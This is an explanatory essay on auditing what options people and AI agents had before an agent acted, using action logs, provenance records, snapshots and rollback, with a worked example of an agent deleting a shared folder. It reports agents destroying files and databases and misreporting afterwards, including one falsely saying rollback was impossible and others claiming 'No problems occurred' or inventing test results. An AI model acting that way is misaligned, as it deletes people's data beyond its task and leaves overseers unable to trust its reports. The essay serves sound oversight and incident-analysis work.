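# Logs, snapshots and rollback as evidence of the options an AI agent had before it acted

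## What an option audit asks, and the records it draws on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, querying databases or sending messages. It can complete its assigned task while destroying options that other people would have wanted to keep. An option audit is a review of which courses of action existed before the agent acted and which of them its action removed. The reviewer works from records that engineers mostly keep for other purposes, chiefly debugging and backup, so the findings depend heavily on what those records happen to contain.

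Suppose a research office keeps its files on a shared drive that is almost full. On a Monday, the office manager tells an agent to free 200 GB. The agent lists the folders by size, finds one with 210 GB of interview recordings that nobody has opened for fourteen months, deletes it, empties the trash and reports success. The following Monday, a journal asks an analyst about one of the interviews and wants an answer by Wednesday, but the recordings are gone.

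The model acts on the drive only by producing text that requests an action, such as listing a directory or deleting a folder. Each request is a tool call, which a surrounding program, the harness, carries out before returning the result to the model as text. The clean-up took three tool calls, and real tasks can also go wrong without anyone noticing at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude, of the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers and came back from lunch to find a year of lecture notes deleted, though Dropbox still had them.

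### What an option depends on

An option is a course of action that a particular person or agent could have taken at a particular moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses a tennis player to separate two senses of "could". At the service line with a racquet and ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so serving is an option for her. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she can serve only in the general sense that she has the training. An audit uses the first sense. Whether the analyst could have got her folder back that Monday depends on the state of the world, her permissions, the tools available to her, what she knew, and the time left.

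An option audit checks the state of the world to see whether the folder or a copy of it still exists, and permissions to see who can access or change it. According to Stony Brook University's *Accessing and Permanently Deleting Trash for a Shared Drive*, only someone with at least Manager access can empty a shared drive's trash on Google Drive, so an agent that emptied it must have had that access. Permissions can also block an option after the files are restored. According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, when an administrator restores items to a user's Drive, the user has to share them again before anyone else can open them.

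Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* reports a case in which tools and time both mattered. The entrepreneur Nick Davidov asked an agent to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder holding 15 years of photographs. The agent used terminal commands, and the files were not in the trash. Davidov recovered them through an iCloud feature that works for only 30 days after deletion. He learned of the feature only by calling Apple, and remarked that it would have been brutal "to not know and let the recovery option expire".

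Knowledge differs from the other four because not knowing about an option doesn't remove it, but does keep people from choosing it on purpose. It makes sense to list such an option as open and note separately who knew about it.

For an agent, "what it knew" means the text available to it when it made its decision, including its instructions, earlier results and anything else it had read. That text can be wrong, as in two cases Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a directory, treated the failed command as a success, and moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent directory, which destroyed them. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. An agent's own account of what people can still do is therefore poor evidence of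 their options. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) define separate formal states for the agent's context and beliefs, which software can always roll back, and for the outside world, which it often cannot.

Google's *Delete or restore a shared drive and its files for your users* suggests that administrators might delete a shared drive when they need storage and know that the drive is no longer in use. The office agent needed storage, but its only evidence that the drive was no longer in use was a last-opened date.

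### The options before and after

Write $O_p(t)$ for the set of options open to party $p$ at moment $t$, given those five things. If $t_0$ is the moment just before the deletion and $t_1$ the moment just after, the loss to $p$ is

$$L_p = O_p(t_0) \setminus O_p(t_1),$$

that is, whatever lies in the first set and not in the second. Before the deletion the analyst could listen to the recordings, copy them to another disk, or work from the published transcripts. Afterwards she has the transcripts, and perhaps a request to an administrator. Her loss consists of listening and copying. The subtraction leaves out gains. The office manager can now save a new 200 GB project, which was the point of the exercise, and anyone judging whether the deletion was worth it has to weigh that separately.

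The subscript $p$ matters as much as the subtraction. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) treats agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, and argues that an evaluation must count an action's effects on everyone's agency, not just one person's. *Be Considerate* (2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that may not know who else is in its environment, so the agent works with a probability distribution over what others might value. The office agent was in roughly that position, since a directory listing may name a folder's owner but not who will want it next week. An audit of the case has to cover the agent, the manager and the analyst. The agent's options matter for a different reason, which is that they show whether it could have freed the space with less harm.

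An audit can also find that options were lost without finding anyone at fault. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. An agent with access to the production server had reportedly wiped the finished season, and the backup had failed. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Whether or not TV4 is right, the effect on its options is fairly clear. It could no longer air the finished edit, but it could cut the season again because the raw footage survived.

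Some options would have lapsed anyway. Google Drive permanently deletes the contents of a shared drive's trash after 30 days, as Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* explains. Had a colleague put the recordings in the trash 28 days before the agent emptied it, the agent would have cost the office two days in which to fetch them out. So the reviewer needs a further set, the options $p$ would have had at some later moment $t$ if the agent had not acted:

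$$L_p^{\text{action}}(t) = O_p^{\text{idle}}(t) \setminus O_p^{\text{act}}(t).$$

Here $O_p^{\text{act}}(t)$ is the set of options that $p$ actually had at time $t$. Google's Drive audit log helps somewhat, because it lists the user who emptied the trash but lists "Google System" when the 30 days ran out. Nobody can record the idle set, though, because it belongs to a week that did not happen, in which the drive stayed full and another colleague might have deleted the same folder by hand.

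### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

The comparison comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents that avoid needless damage without a programmer having to list every vase they must not break. Their measure takes each possible state $x_i$ of the environment and compares how easily the agent can reach it from the current state $c$ with how easily it could have done so from a baseline state $b$. It then averages the losses over all $N$ states:

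$$D(c, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(b \to x_i) - R(c \to x_i)\big).$$

The reachability $R(c \to x_i)$ is 1 if the agent is already in $x_i$, shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach it grows, and is 0 if there is no route. Taking the maximum with zero discards gains in reachability, just as the set subtraction does. In a toy office with four possible states, two of which contain the recordings, permanent deletion puts two of the four out of reach, so the measure is 2/4, or 0.5, if we ignore the number of steps. The penalty subtracted from the agent's reward is this figure times a chosen weight. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

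Choosing a baseline for the penalty is difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes that others make, and Krakovna and colleagues found that their agent learned to prevent them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it knocked a dish off the conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

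Their remedy compares each action with doing nothing at that step, then runs both branches forward to reveal delayed damage. An audit needs the forward run too. If the agent had only moved the folder to the trash, the recordings would have been recoverable all Monday but gone a month later, even if nobody did anything more.

The analogy is limited because Krakovna and colleagues worked with small gridworlds, where a program can enumerate the states. Nobody can list every state of an office, and averaging evenly over them would give the recordings no more weight than the order of icons on a desktop. A reviewer therefore has to name the options that mattered to somebody and find evidence for each.

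### What happened, what can come back, and what else was possible

People reviewing an incident easily confuse three questions. The first is what happened, which a log records. The second is whether anyone can return the system to an earlier saved state, which is called rollback. The third is what else the agent, or anyone else, could have done, which an option audit examines.

An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions well and another not at all. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on an agent clearing out a test area that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The index of Git, the developer's version-control system, survived, so he could still list thousands of filenames, but the stored contents of those files were gone.

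*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies tool calls by how far someone can reverse them. It sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A log may meet only the first. Restoring a whole saved file can also erase a colleague's work, as it did in all eight runs of the paper's file tests that included a later edit by another person.

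If the office had an exact copy of every file from one second before the deletion, an administrator could restore the recordings in a minute. That would still leave open whether the agent could have freed 200 GB some other way. The copy may well contain 200 GB of duplicate video elsewhere on the drive, which is useful evidence of what was there to delete. It will not show whether the agent had a tool for moving folders to cheaper storage, whether its permissions covered the duplicates, whether it had read the office's rule on keeping recordings, or whether the manager had time to ask around before the drive filled up. And if the analyst discovers the loss on Thursday, restoring the recordings will be too late for her Wednesday deadline.

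### Matching the records to the definition

Five kinds of record supply most of the evidence.

| Record | What it is | What it documents |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | A time-ordered record of what the agent did, what it tried to do and what the system refused | Tools and permissions, as far as the agent tried them; the timing of each call |
| Provenance record | A record of what each step relied on: inputs, sources, permissions, earlier steps | What the agent knew, and the authority behind a call |
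| Snapshot | A saved copy of some state at one moment; many products call it a checkpoint | The state of the world at that moment |
| Staging area | A place that holds the agent's changes apart from the real data until someone accepts or rejects them | The state before and after, side by side, and the time people had to object |
| Journal | An append-only list of changes from which software can rebuild a state or reverse a change | The state of the world between snapshots |

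The records overlap, and in an emergency people use whatever survives. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot had no daily backup when an agent deleted his home directory, but rebuilt most of it from Git, session logs and other surviving data.

The table is weakest on permissions and tools. A successful deletion proves that the agent could delete, and a refusal proves that one route was closed, but an action log contains nothing about routes the agent never tried. To identify those, a reviewer needs the configuration as it stood that day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports list the actions each tool enables, and that developers retain details of how the agent gained access to the tool and of the tool's state before, during and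 after use. The EU's AI Act requires less. It sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, under duties for high-risk systems that start in December 2027, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it prescribes no specific fields for tool calls.

Evidence of how much time was left to undo an action is mostly outside the agent's records, in the retention rules of the services it used. For a user's own Drive, Google gives administrators 25 days to restore files after the user empties the trash. Google says a large restoration may take several days and stops if it reaches the storage limit, so an office that has already filled the space it freed may be unable to restore everything.

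What the agent knew is harder to establish than what it did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reviewer without a provenance record has to infer the connection. When they check whether an agent complied with a policy, they allow three verdicts: compliant, in violation, or undecidable because the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. They prove that one such missing field makes the policy uncheckable, however many events the log holds. The same reasoning applies to options. If nobody saved the list of tools that the harness offered the agent that Monday, and no other record fills the gap, a reviewer cannot determine whether the agent could have moved the recordings to cheaper storage.

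## Action logs and provenance records

The harness writes most of the entries in an action log, and a single tool call can produce half a dozen. The table follows one call from the office case through a fairly complete log. It is the call that emptied the trash, because until then someone could still have recovered the recordings. The table adds a time-out and a retry, which were not in the original case, to show how they appear in a log.

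| Event | Entry in the log | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10:42:07, "empty trash" | The agent had this tool and chose to use it |
| Arguments | The whole shared drive | How much the agent asked to remove |
| Permission check | Manager access: passed | The agent's permissions for this action at this moment |
| Approval | Accepted, source: configuration | Nobody looked at this call before it ran |
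| Execution | Started 10:42:08 | The earliest moment at which files could have gone |
| Result | 10:42:38, time-out | The harness received no confirmation either way |
| Retry | 10:42:45, same request; success at 10:42:51 | The latest moment at which any recording could have survived |

### Reading the fields

A tool call's arguments matter because the tool's name reveals little about the scope of the action. Emptying the trash of a whole drive also removes whatever colleagues threw away that week, so a reviewer who sees only the tool's name will probably undercount the people affected. The arguments can also show that the agent had a narrower option. If the tool accepts a folder name, the agent could have removed only the recordings.

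The approval entry is evidence of the manager's options as well as the agent's. The log format that Anthropic documents records whether each call was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision, which may be the configuration, a hook (a script that the harness runs to check calls) or the user. It also distinguishes a user's permanent permission from a temporary one. If the manager gave a temporary permission at 10:42, she could have refused that call. If the source is a permanent permission from last spring, she had her chance to refuse then, when she was probably not thinking about interview recordings.

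Refusals are harder to interpret. Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, can send a call to a classifier, a model that judges whether the call should go ahead. According to Anthropic, Cowork denies the call if that check can't run. A denial in the log may therefore mean that the classifier rejected the call, or that a server was briefly down and the same call might have gone through at another time. The classifier's verdict distinguishes the two cases, but only Claude Desktop 3.1623.0 and later versions send it, so the reviewer also has to find out which version was running.

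Some systems change a tool call before letting it through. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a layer between agents and tools that allows, blocks or sanitizes each call, or escalates it to a person. Sanitizing alters the call's content, for example by removing confidential text or capping a number. The log should then include both versions of the call, because the one the tool carried out differs from the one the agent requested. Their event record covers the call's parameters, the decision, the results of the policy check and links to earlier events.

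The result field contains only what the tool reported. When a call times out, the drive may still finish the job after the harness stops waiting, so the recordings could have disappeared at any point between 10:42:08 and 10:42:51. This uncertainty is harmless here, but it would matter if a colleague had tried to restore a file at 10:42:40.

Retries are easy to miss in action logs. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the events that OpenAI's coding agent Codex emits. In that list, API requests have an attempt number but tool events do not, so a reviewer has to recognise a repeated tool call from its name, content and timing. Finding these repeats is useful because an identical second call suggests a glitch, while a second call with altered arguments just after a refusal may be an attempt to get around the refusal.

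Codex logs its approval policy and sandbox mode (the limits on what its commands can touch) only once, at the start of a session. This saves space, but if that event goes missing, the log no longer shows the general permissions for any of the calls that followed.

### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a log falls short. They start from the verdict that an auditor ought to be able to give,

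$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action under review, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection against tampering with the record. Each part of the verdict needs its own evidence, which gives five dimensions.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage; record fidelity |
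| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action complied? | Share of policies that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-step scale, from no protection to digital signatures |

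Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that left any trace at all:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|\{s_i \in S_{\text{rel}} : \hat F(s_i) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}.$$

Here $S_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant actions, and $\hat F(s_i)$ is the set of fields about action $s_i$ that an auditor can recover. Record fidelity then looks only at the actions that did leave a trace, $S_{\text{cov}}$, and averages how much of each one survives:

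$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|} \sum_{s_i \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s_i) \cap \hat F(s_i)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s_i)|},$$

where $F_{\text{obs}}(s_i)$ is the smallest set of fields that an auditor needs to reconstruct what the action did.

Suppose an agent took ten relevant actions during a longer clean-up and the log contains eight of them. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8. If each of the eight needs five fields (say tool, arguments, time, decision and result), the log should hold 40 fields, and if it holds 30, fidelity is 30/40, or 0.75. Dividing the totals works here only because every action needs the same number of fields. Fidelity is the average share of required fields recorded per action, so if one action needs one field and has it, while another needs nine and has one, fidelity is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.56, although the log holds only two of the ten fields.

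Coverage and fidelity measure different faults. A log that lists every database query but omits what the agent asked and what came back has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. Neither measure accounts for which actions are missing. The reviewer loses some evidence of what the agent knew if the two unlogged actions were directory listings, but loses the action under audit if one of them emptied the trash. Calculating coverage also requires a separate count of the agent's actions, because a reviewer can't tell from a log with eight entries that there should have been ten.

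Lifecycle coverage deals with phases instead of single actions. A phase is an unbroken run of steps of one kind, such as an attempt, a refusal or an approval. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of phases that actually occurred, then

$$\text{LPC} = \frac{|\{I \in \mathcal I : I \text{ is observed}\}|}{|\mathcal I|}, \qquad \text{GB} = \sum_{I \text{ not observed}} |I|.$$

The second quantity, the gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases, measured in steps or in time. It is included because a log that covers 90% of the phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

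Nian and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains the query and the email. It omits the agent's first attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, the retry with new wording, and a person's approval of the second version. If we count these as six phases of one step each, lifecycle coverage is 2/6 and the gap burden is 4. All four missing steps would be relevant to an option audit. The block shows that one route was closed, and the person who approved the second version could have refused it.

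A low score could mean either that a phase went unrecorded or that it never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends, and they treat the measurement as an open problem. They give no guidance on what score is good enough, and they have not yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions.

Delay seems a weak reason to keep sparse logs. Aegis, a checking layer from the same research group, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool, full arguments, output, time and decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These errors are a minor concern for an option audit, because a blocked call shows that an option was unavailable in practice, even if the people who wrote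 the policy meant to allow it.

### How one missing field makes a question undecidable

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* covers missing fields. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a policy $\pi$ depends on, and $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could help to decide it. If some field $f$ in $F_\pi$ is absent from the record of every step in $S_\pi$, then $\pi$ is undecidable, because a verdict requires every field in $F_\pi$ and $f$ can't be recovered from any of those records.

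Nian and colleagues say this is "not a deep result", and much of it follows from how they define a verdict. In practice, which rules can be checked depends on the schema, the fixed list of fields that a log can hold, which someone chooses before the agent acts. If the schema has no field for approvals, no rule about approval can be checked for any action, however many actions are logged.

A log that contains every field can also be inadequate if an entry is out of date. Suppose the harness recorded the agent's permissions at 9:00 and an administrator changed them at 10:00. The log has a permissions field, so the proposition does not rule it out, but the reviewer still doesn't know what the agent could do at 10:42.

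Nian and colleagues wrote the proposition for compliance with policies, and applying it to options extends their work. No program can check "milder", so a reviewer who asks "was a milder action allowed?" first has to name a candidate, such as moving the recordings to an archive disk. Answering the question then requires at least three facts about 10:42: whether the harness offered a tool for moving folders, whether the agent's permissions covered both the folder and the archive, and whether the archive had 210 GB free. If the schema leaves out the tools or the permissions in force, and no other record supplies them, the question is undecidable.

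Sometimes another entry supplies the missing fact. If the log shows the agent moving a different folder to the archive at 10:15, it had the archiving tool half an hour before the deletion.

OpenTelemetry is a common open standard for the data that running software reports about itself. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the list of tools available to the agent an opt-in field, so a developer who follows the defaults records the tools the agent used but not the others it could have used.

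Even a saved tool list may overstate the options an agent had. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype of their system on three applications, with 25 ordinary runs and 25 altered runs of each. In the altered runs, they showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools without changing its permissions. The agents proposed 187 calls outside their permissions, compared with 16 in the ordinary runs, and the system refused every one. A reviewer with only the tool list from an altered run would have thought the agents had options they did not have. An audit therefore needs a record of both the tools the model could see and the permissions the system enforced.

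The same prototype starts from a specification file that lists each agent's tools, the other agents it may delegate to, its spending limits and the calls that need a person's approval. The file can also list further tools that an agent may acquire if someone agrees, which count as options because the agent could have requested them. A dated copy of the file would largely show which milder actions the agent could have taken, as long as every call went through the layer that enforces it.

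### What each step relied on

An action log records the order of events, but that order is a poor guide to the reasons for them. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the booking goes wrong even though every step ran in the right order, because the confirmation relied on the old price.

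A provenance record links each step to its inputs. Zhao grades these links by how they are known. A link is observed if the log shows the access, as when one step writes a file and a later one opens it. It is declared if developers added logging to capture it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption, such as that every step used everything before it. Even an observed link proves only that two steps touched the same thing, because an agent can open a file and ignore it.

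Most existing logs have no such links, so Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, reconstruct them afterwards. Their system collects the identifying strings in each tool's response, such as file names, paths and web addresses. When the arguments of a later call contain one of those strings, it draws an exact link. In symbols, with $K(e_j)$ for the strings that identify an item $e_j$ from call $j$, and $\text{refs}(c_i)$ for the references in the arguments of call $c_i$, it draws the link if

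$$K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(c_i) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad j < i.$$

The system then looks for weaker evidence, such as a search term or table column that appears in both places, and stores these matches as candidates. Finally, a language model proposes corrections, and the system accepts only those that fit the order of events and the graph's format. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a cautious reviewer can discard all but the exact links.

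In the office case, the first call returned a listing that included the interview folder, its size and the date someone last opened it. The deletion call named the folder, so the system would draw an exact link from the listing to the deletion. But the link would not show whether the agent relied on the size, the date or both, since neither appears in the deletion call's arguments.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics calculation in which several constants feed into one intermediate value, which then feeds into two further calculations. The steps in this example depend on each other mostly through numbers passed from one tool to the next. A decision to delete something is harder to trace, because the reason for it may never pass through a tool. It is also unclear how accurate the links are in general. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs and call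 the first results promising, but they have no proper benchmark yet.

Zhao's own experiment gives some reason for caution. Using six collections of agent runs, Zhao trained a simple model to predict which runs had failed, partly from summaries of the observed links. Zhao then repeated the test with fake links, keeping the number of links per step but pointing them to different earlier steps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored an average of 0.0003 lower with the real links than with the fake ones, which is essentially no difference. None of the six collections showed a reliable advantage from the real links.

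This result is weaker evidence against reconstructed links than it may appear. Two of the four summaries could not change when Zhao rewired the links, so the test had limited power to detect an effect. A link can also be correct but useless for predicting failure. Still, the result suggests that a plausible-looking graph deserves little trust until someone has checked its individual links.

### The agent's account and an independent one

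A developer can have an agent write down its reasons as it works instead of reconstructing them later. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record in which the agent states what it intended, observed and inferred at each step. The record also keeps each version of the agent's plan and the observation that led to each revision.

Their running example is an agent that investigates a database failure. The agent checks whether a service is running. It might do so because it is working through every layer of the system in turn, or because it has spotted a telltale code in an error message. The tool call would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not infer the intention from it. The model's surrounding text may contain the reason, but not in a form that is easy to compare across a thousand investigations.

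Whether such written reasons are true is a separate problem, but the tool calls in the record are open to checking. Vispute and Kadam collect a second set of data in three places that the agent does not control:

- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
- A trap in the command line logs each command before it runs.
- A background process logs files that appear, change or disappear in the agent's working folders.

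The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a script compares them with the agent's account. The agent left out any action that appears only in the independent logs, and may have invented any that appears only in its own account. The script also compares inputs. In one of Vispute and Kadam's examples, an agent reports searching in the Montreal region when it sent a request for Ashburn. The comparison produces a score between 0 and 1, which they call fidelity. It measures agreement between two accounts, whereas the record fidelity of Nian and colleagues measures how complete one account is.

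The independent logs help with the denominator problem because they count actions independently of the agent, but they would probably miss actions taken inside a script. If the office agent had written a short script that contacted the drive service directly, the command log would contain the script's name, and nothing would record the request to empty the trash. Vispute and Kadam describe a preliminary deployment and a plan for evaluation, so it is too early to know how often the comparison catches real discrepancies.

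The record preserves some evidence of the agent's options. It opens with the agent's permissions, who delegated the task, and the versions of the model and the prompt. In the database example, the agent's listed permission is to read monitoring data for the payments service. The agent ends by recommending that someone restart the cluster software on the failed machine. Under the listed permissions, it could not restart the software itself, so a recommendation was about as far as it could go.

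### What the agent read and what it could have read

For information, Vispute and Kadam deliberately record what entered the agent's context and leave out what the agent could have queried, a principle they call "retrieval provenance over availability provenance". In the example, the record lists the search query and the three passages it returned, which came to 2,840 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but not the rest of the library.

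There are good reasons not to log every document an agent could have reached, and one is volume. For a stylised ten-step investigation, Vispute and Kadam estimate that their record takes 25 to 130 KB, against about 560 KB for a series of full checkpoints of the agent's state. A list of all the documents within reach, renewed at every step, could easily be much larger than either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* raises similar concerns about data size and performance even for capturing just the content that models process. It also raises a privacy concern, because users may type in personal information.

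The other reason is relevance, since the agent did not work from documents it never opened. A list of ten thousand files the agent didn't read doesn't help someone find out why it deleted a folder, and may well cause them to miss the important passage.

For an option audit, though, the material the agent did not read is often the evidence. Suppose the office had a written rule that staff must keep interview recordings for five years. A record of retrieved information would show that the agent never read the rule, but not whether the agent could search the place where it was stored, whether the agent's account had access, or whether the rule was already there that Monday. Those details determine whether the audit finds that the agent had the option of checking the rule and did not take it, or that the people who set up the agent could have given it the means to check but had not.

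For things that change slowly, such as the tool list and the permissions, a compromise is to have the harness save each version once and put a short version number in every log entry. If the tools change twice in a month, the month's log needs three copies of the list. This also works for a library of office rules, but it works badly for an inbox or the open web, where the available material changes by the minute and nobody will store all of it.

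Actions that the agent considered and rejected are another kind of evidence. The Agent Execution Record has a field for rejected alternatives, but the published example lists rejected explanations of the database failure, such as a network fault, rather than actions the agent might have taken. Developers should also log rejected plans, how the agent broke its goal into parts, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. If the office agent had noted that it could delete duplicate videos but finding them would take an hour, the reviewer would have a specific alternative to check.

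A reviewer would still need to check an agent's list of rejected plans. The agent can reject a plan that was never possible, or dismiss a workable one as impossible, as Replit's agent did with the rollback. The list also contains only the plans the agent thought of, so it would omit any milder action the agent overlooked, which is what a reviewer would most like to find.

### How common these records are

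Researchers have worked much less on accounting for agents' actions than on improving agents' memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. It classifies 269 of them as dealing with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 88, about a fifth, address audit, and 27, or 6%, provide any way to roll back.

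The figure of 27 is generous because it combines reverting a stored fact, making up for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after the stored information became corrupted, or what resources it took.

Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates, not a census. They deliberately searched for work on audit, deletion and rollback, so the true shares may well be lower. The counts also cover publications, not what companies have built into their products.

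They explain that audit is weak because it depends on records made much earlier. If an agent's memory does not record where each item came from and which actions it influenced, an auditor can inspect what the memory contains today but cannot trace how it led to a past action. The share of works that deal with forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed below 10%.

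## Snapshots and staging of files and running programs

An action log contains the text of a command, but the text may reveal little about what the command did to the files. For example, when an agent builds a program, it may trigger a script in a third-party package that deletes files the agent never named. To find out which files existed before the command and which survived it, a reviewer needs a snapshot of the earlier state or a staging area that kept the agent's changes away from the real files.

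### How often agents lose files for good

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The figures below cover the first two groups, 207 reports in all. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels.

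Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to reverse (for example, with one Git command), and 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped disk than about one they fixed in a minute, so 40% is likely too high for agent accidents in general. The 40% also appears to include leaked passwords and keys, which restoring a snapshot cannot make secret again.

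In 68% of the cases where the agents' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In another 21%, they recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11%, they gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. A reviewer who relied on the agent's own report would therefore have learned of the harm in about one case in five.

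Logs did not always help. One agent deleted all of its user's files in the home directory, and the logs did not capture the exact command. In another case, Cowork copied legal documents and then deleted the originals, which would look careful in an action log. But the originals on the disk were zero-byte iCloud placeholders, so the copies were empty and the user lost 110 documents. A listing of file sizes would have shown that the files were empty. A snapshot of the disk would probably not have saved the documents, because it would have contained the same placeholders.

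### Copy-on-write

A copy-on-write snapshot shares stored data with the live files until something changes. A full copy of the office's 210 GB of recordings would need another 210 GB and a long wait. With copy-on-write, when a program changes part of a file, the system writes the new version somewhere else and keeps the old part for the snapshot. If an agent changes 4 KB of a 1 GB file, the snapshot takes up about 4 KB plus some bookkeeping data. Some systems copy the whole file at the first change, so even a small edit to a 1 GB file uses another 1 GB.

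Deletion works the same way. The file's name disappears from the live version, but its data stays on the disk because the snapshot still refers to it. This helps an audit, but the office's disk would be as full after the clean-up as before. The manager would get her 200 GB only when somebody discarded the snapshot, and with it the option of restoring the recordings. Snapshots take up little extra space when little data changes, as in most programming work, but they take up a lot after large deletions.

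### Hidden Git repositories

Many coding tools take snapshots with Git, because Git stores each distinct version of a file once, however many snapshots include it. These tools create a second repository outside the project to track the project's files, so the snapshots don't change the developer's own Git history.

The tools differ in when they save snapshots. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the coding agent Gemini CLI takes one after the user approves a tool that modifies files and before the tool runs. It also saves the conversation so far and the pending tool call. This combination is useful for an option audit because it links the state of the files to what the agent had read and what it proposed to do.

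*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the files at every model call and tool call. Each log entry lists a snapshot from before the call and one from after it, so a reviewer can see which of the saved files the call changed, even if it ran a script whose contents nobody logged.

Docker's *Snapshots* and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* are unusually precise about what their tools do not save. Docker Agent saves at the boundaries of a turn, which is one user message and the agent's work in response. Nous Research's Hermes Agent saves before its file tools run and before certain shell commands. According to its documentation, another tool, Cline, saves after each tool use and includes files that Git does not track.

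| Tool | When it saves | What it leaves out | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file-changing tool runs | Files outside the project | Off |
| Docker Agent | At turn boundaries, if files changed | Ignored files; new files over 2 MiB; everything outside the agent's working directory; any folder not under Git | Off |
| Hermes Agent | Before file tools and listed commands, at most once per directory per turn | Files over 10 MB; directories with more than 50,000 files; the home directory as a whole; uncommitted work in nested repositories; files inside containers | Off |
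| Cline | After each tool use | Files outside the workspace | On |
| AgentRewind | At every model call and tool call | Git's own data; secrets; caches and build folders; empty directories; most permission settings | Research system |

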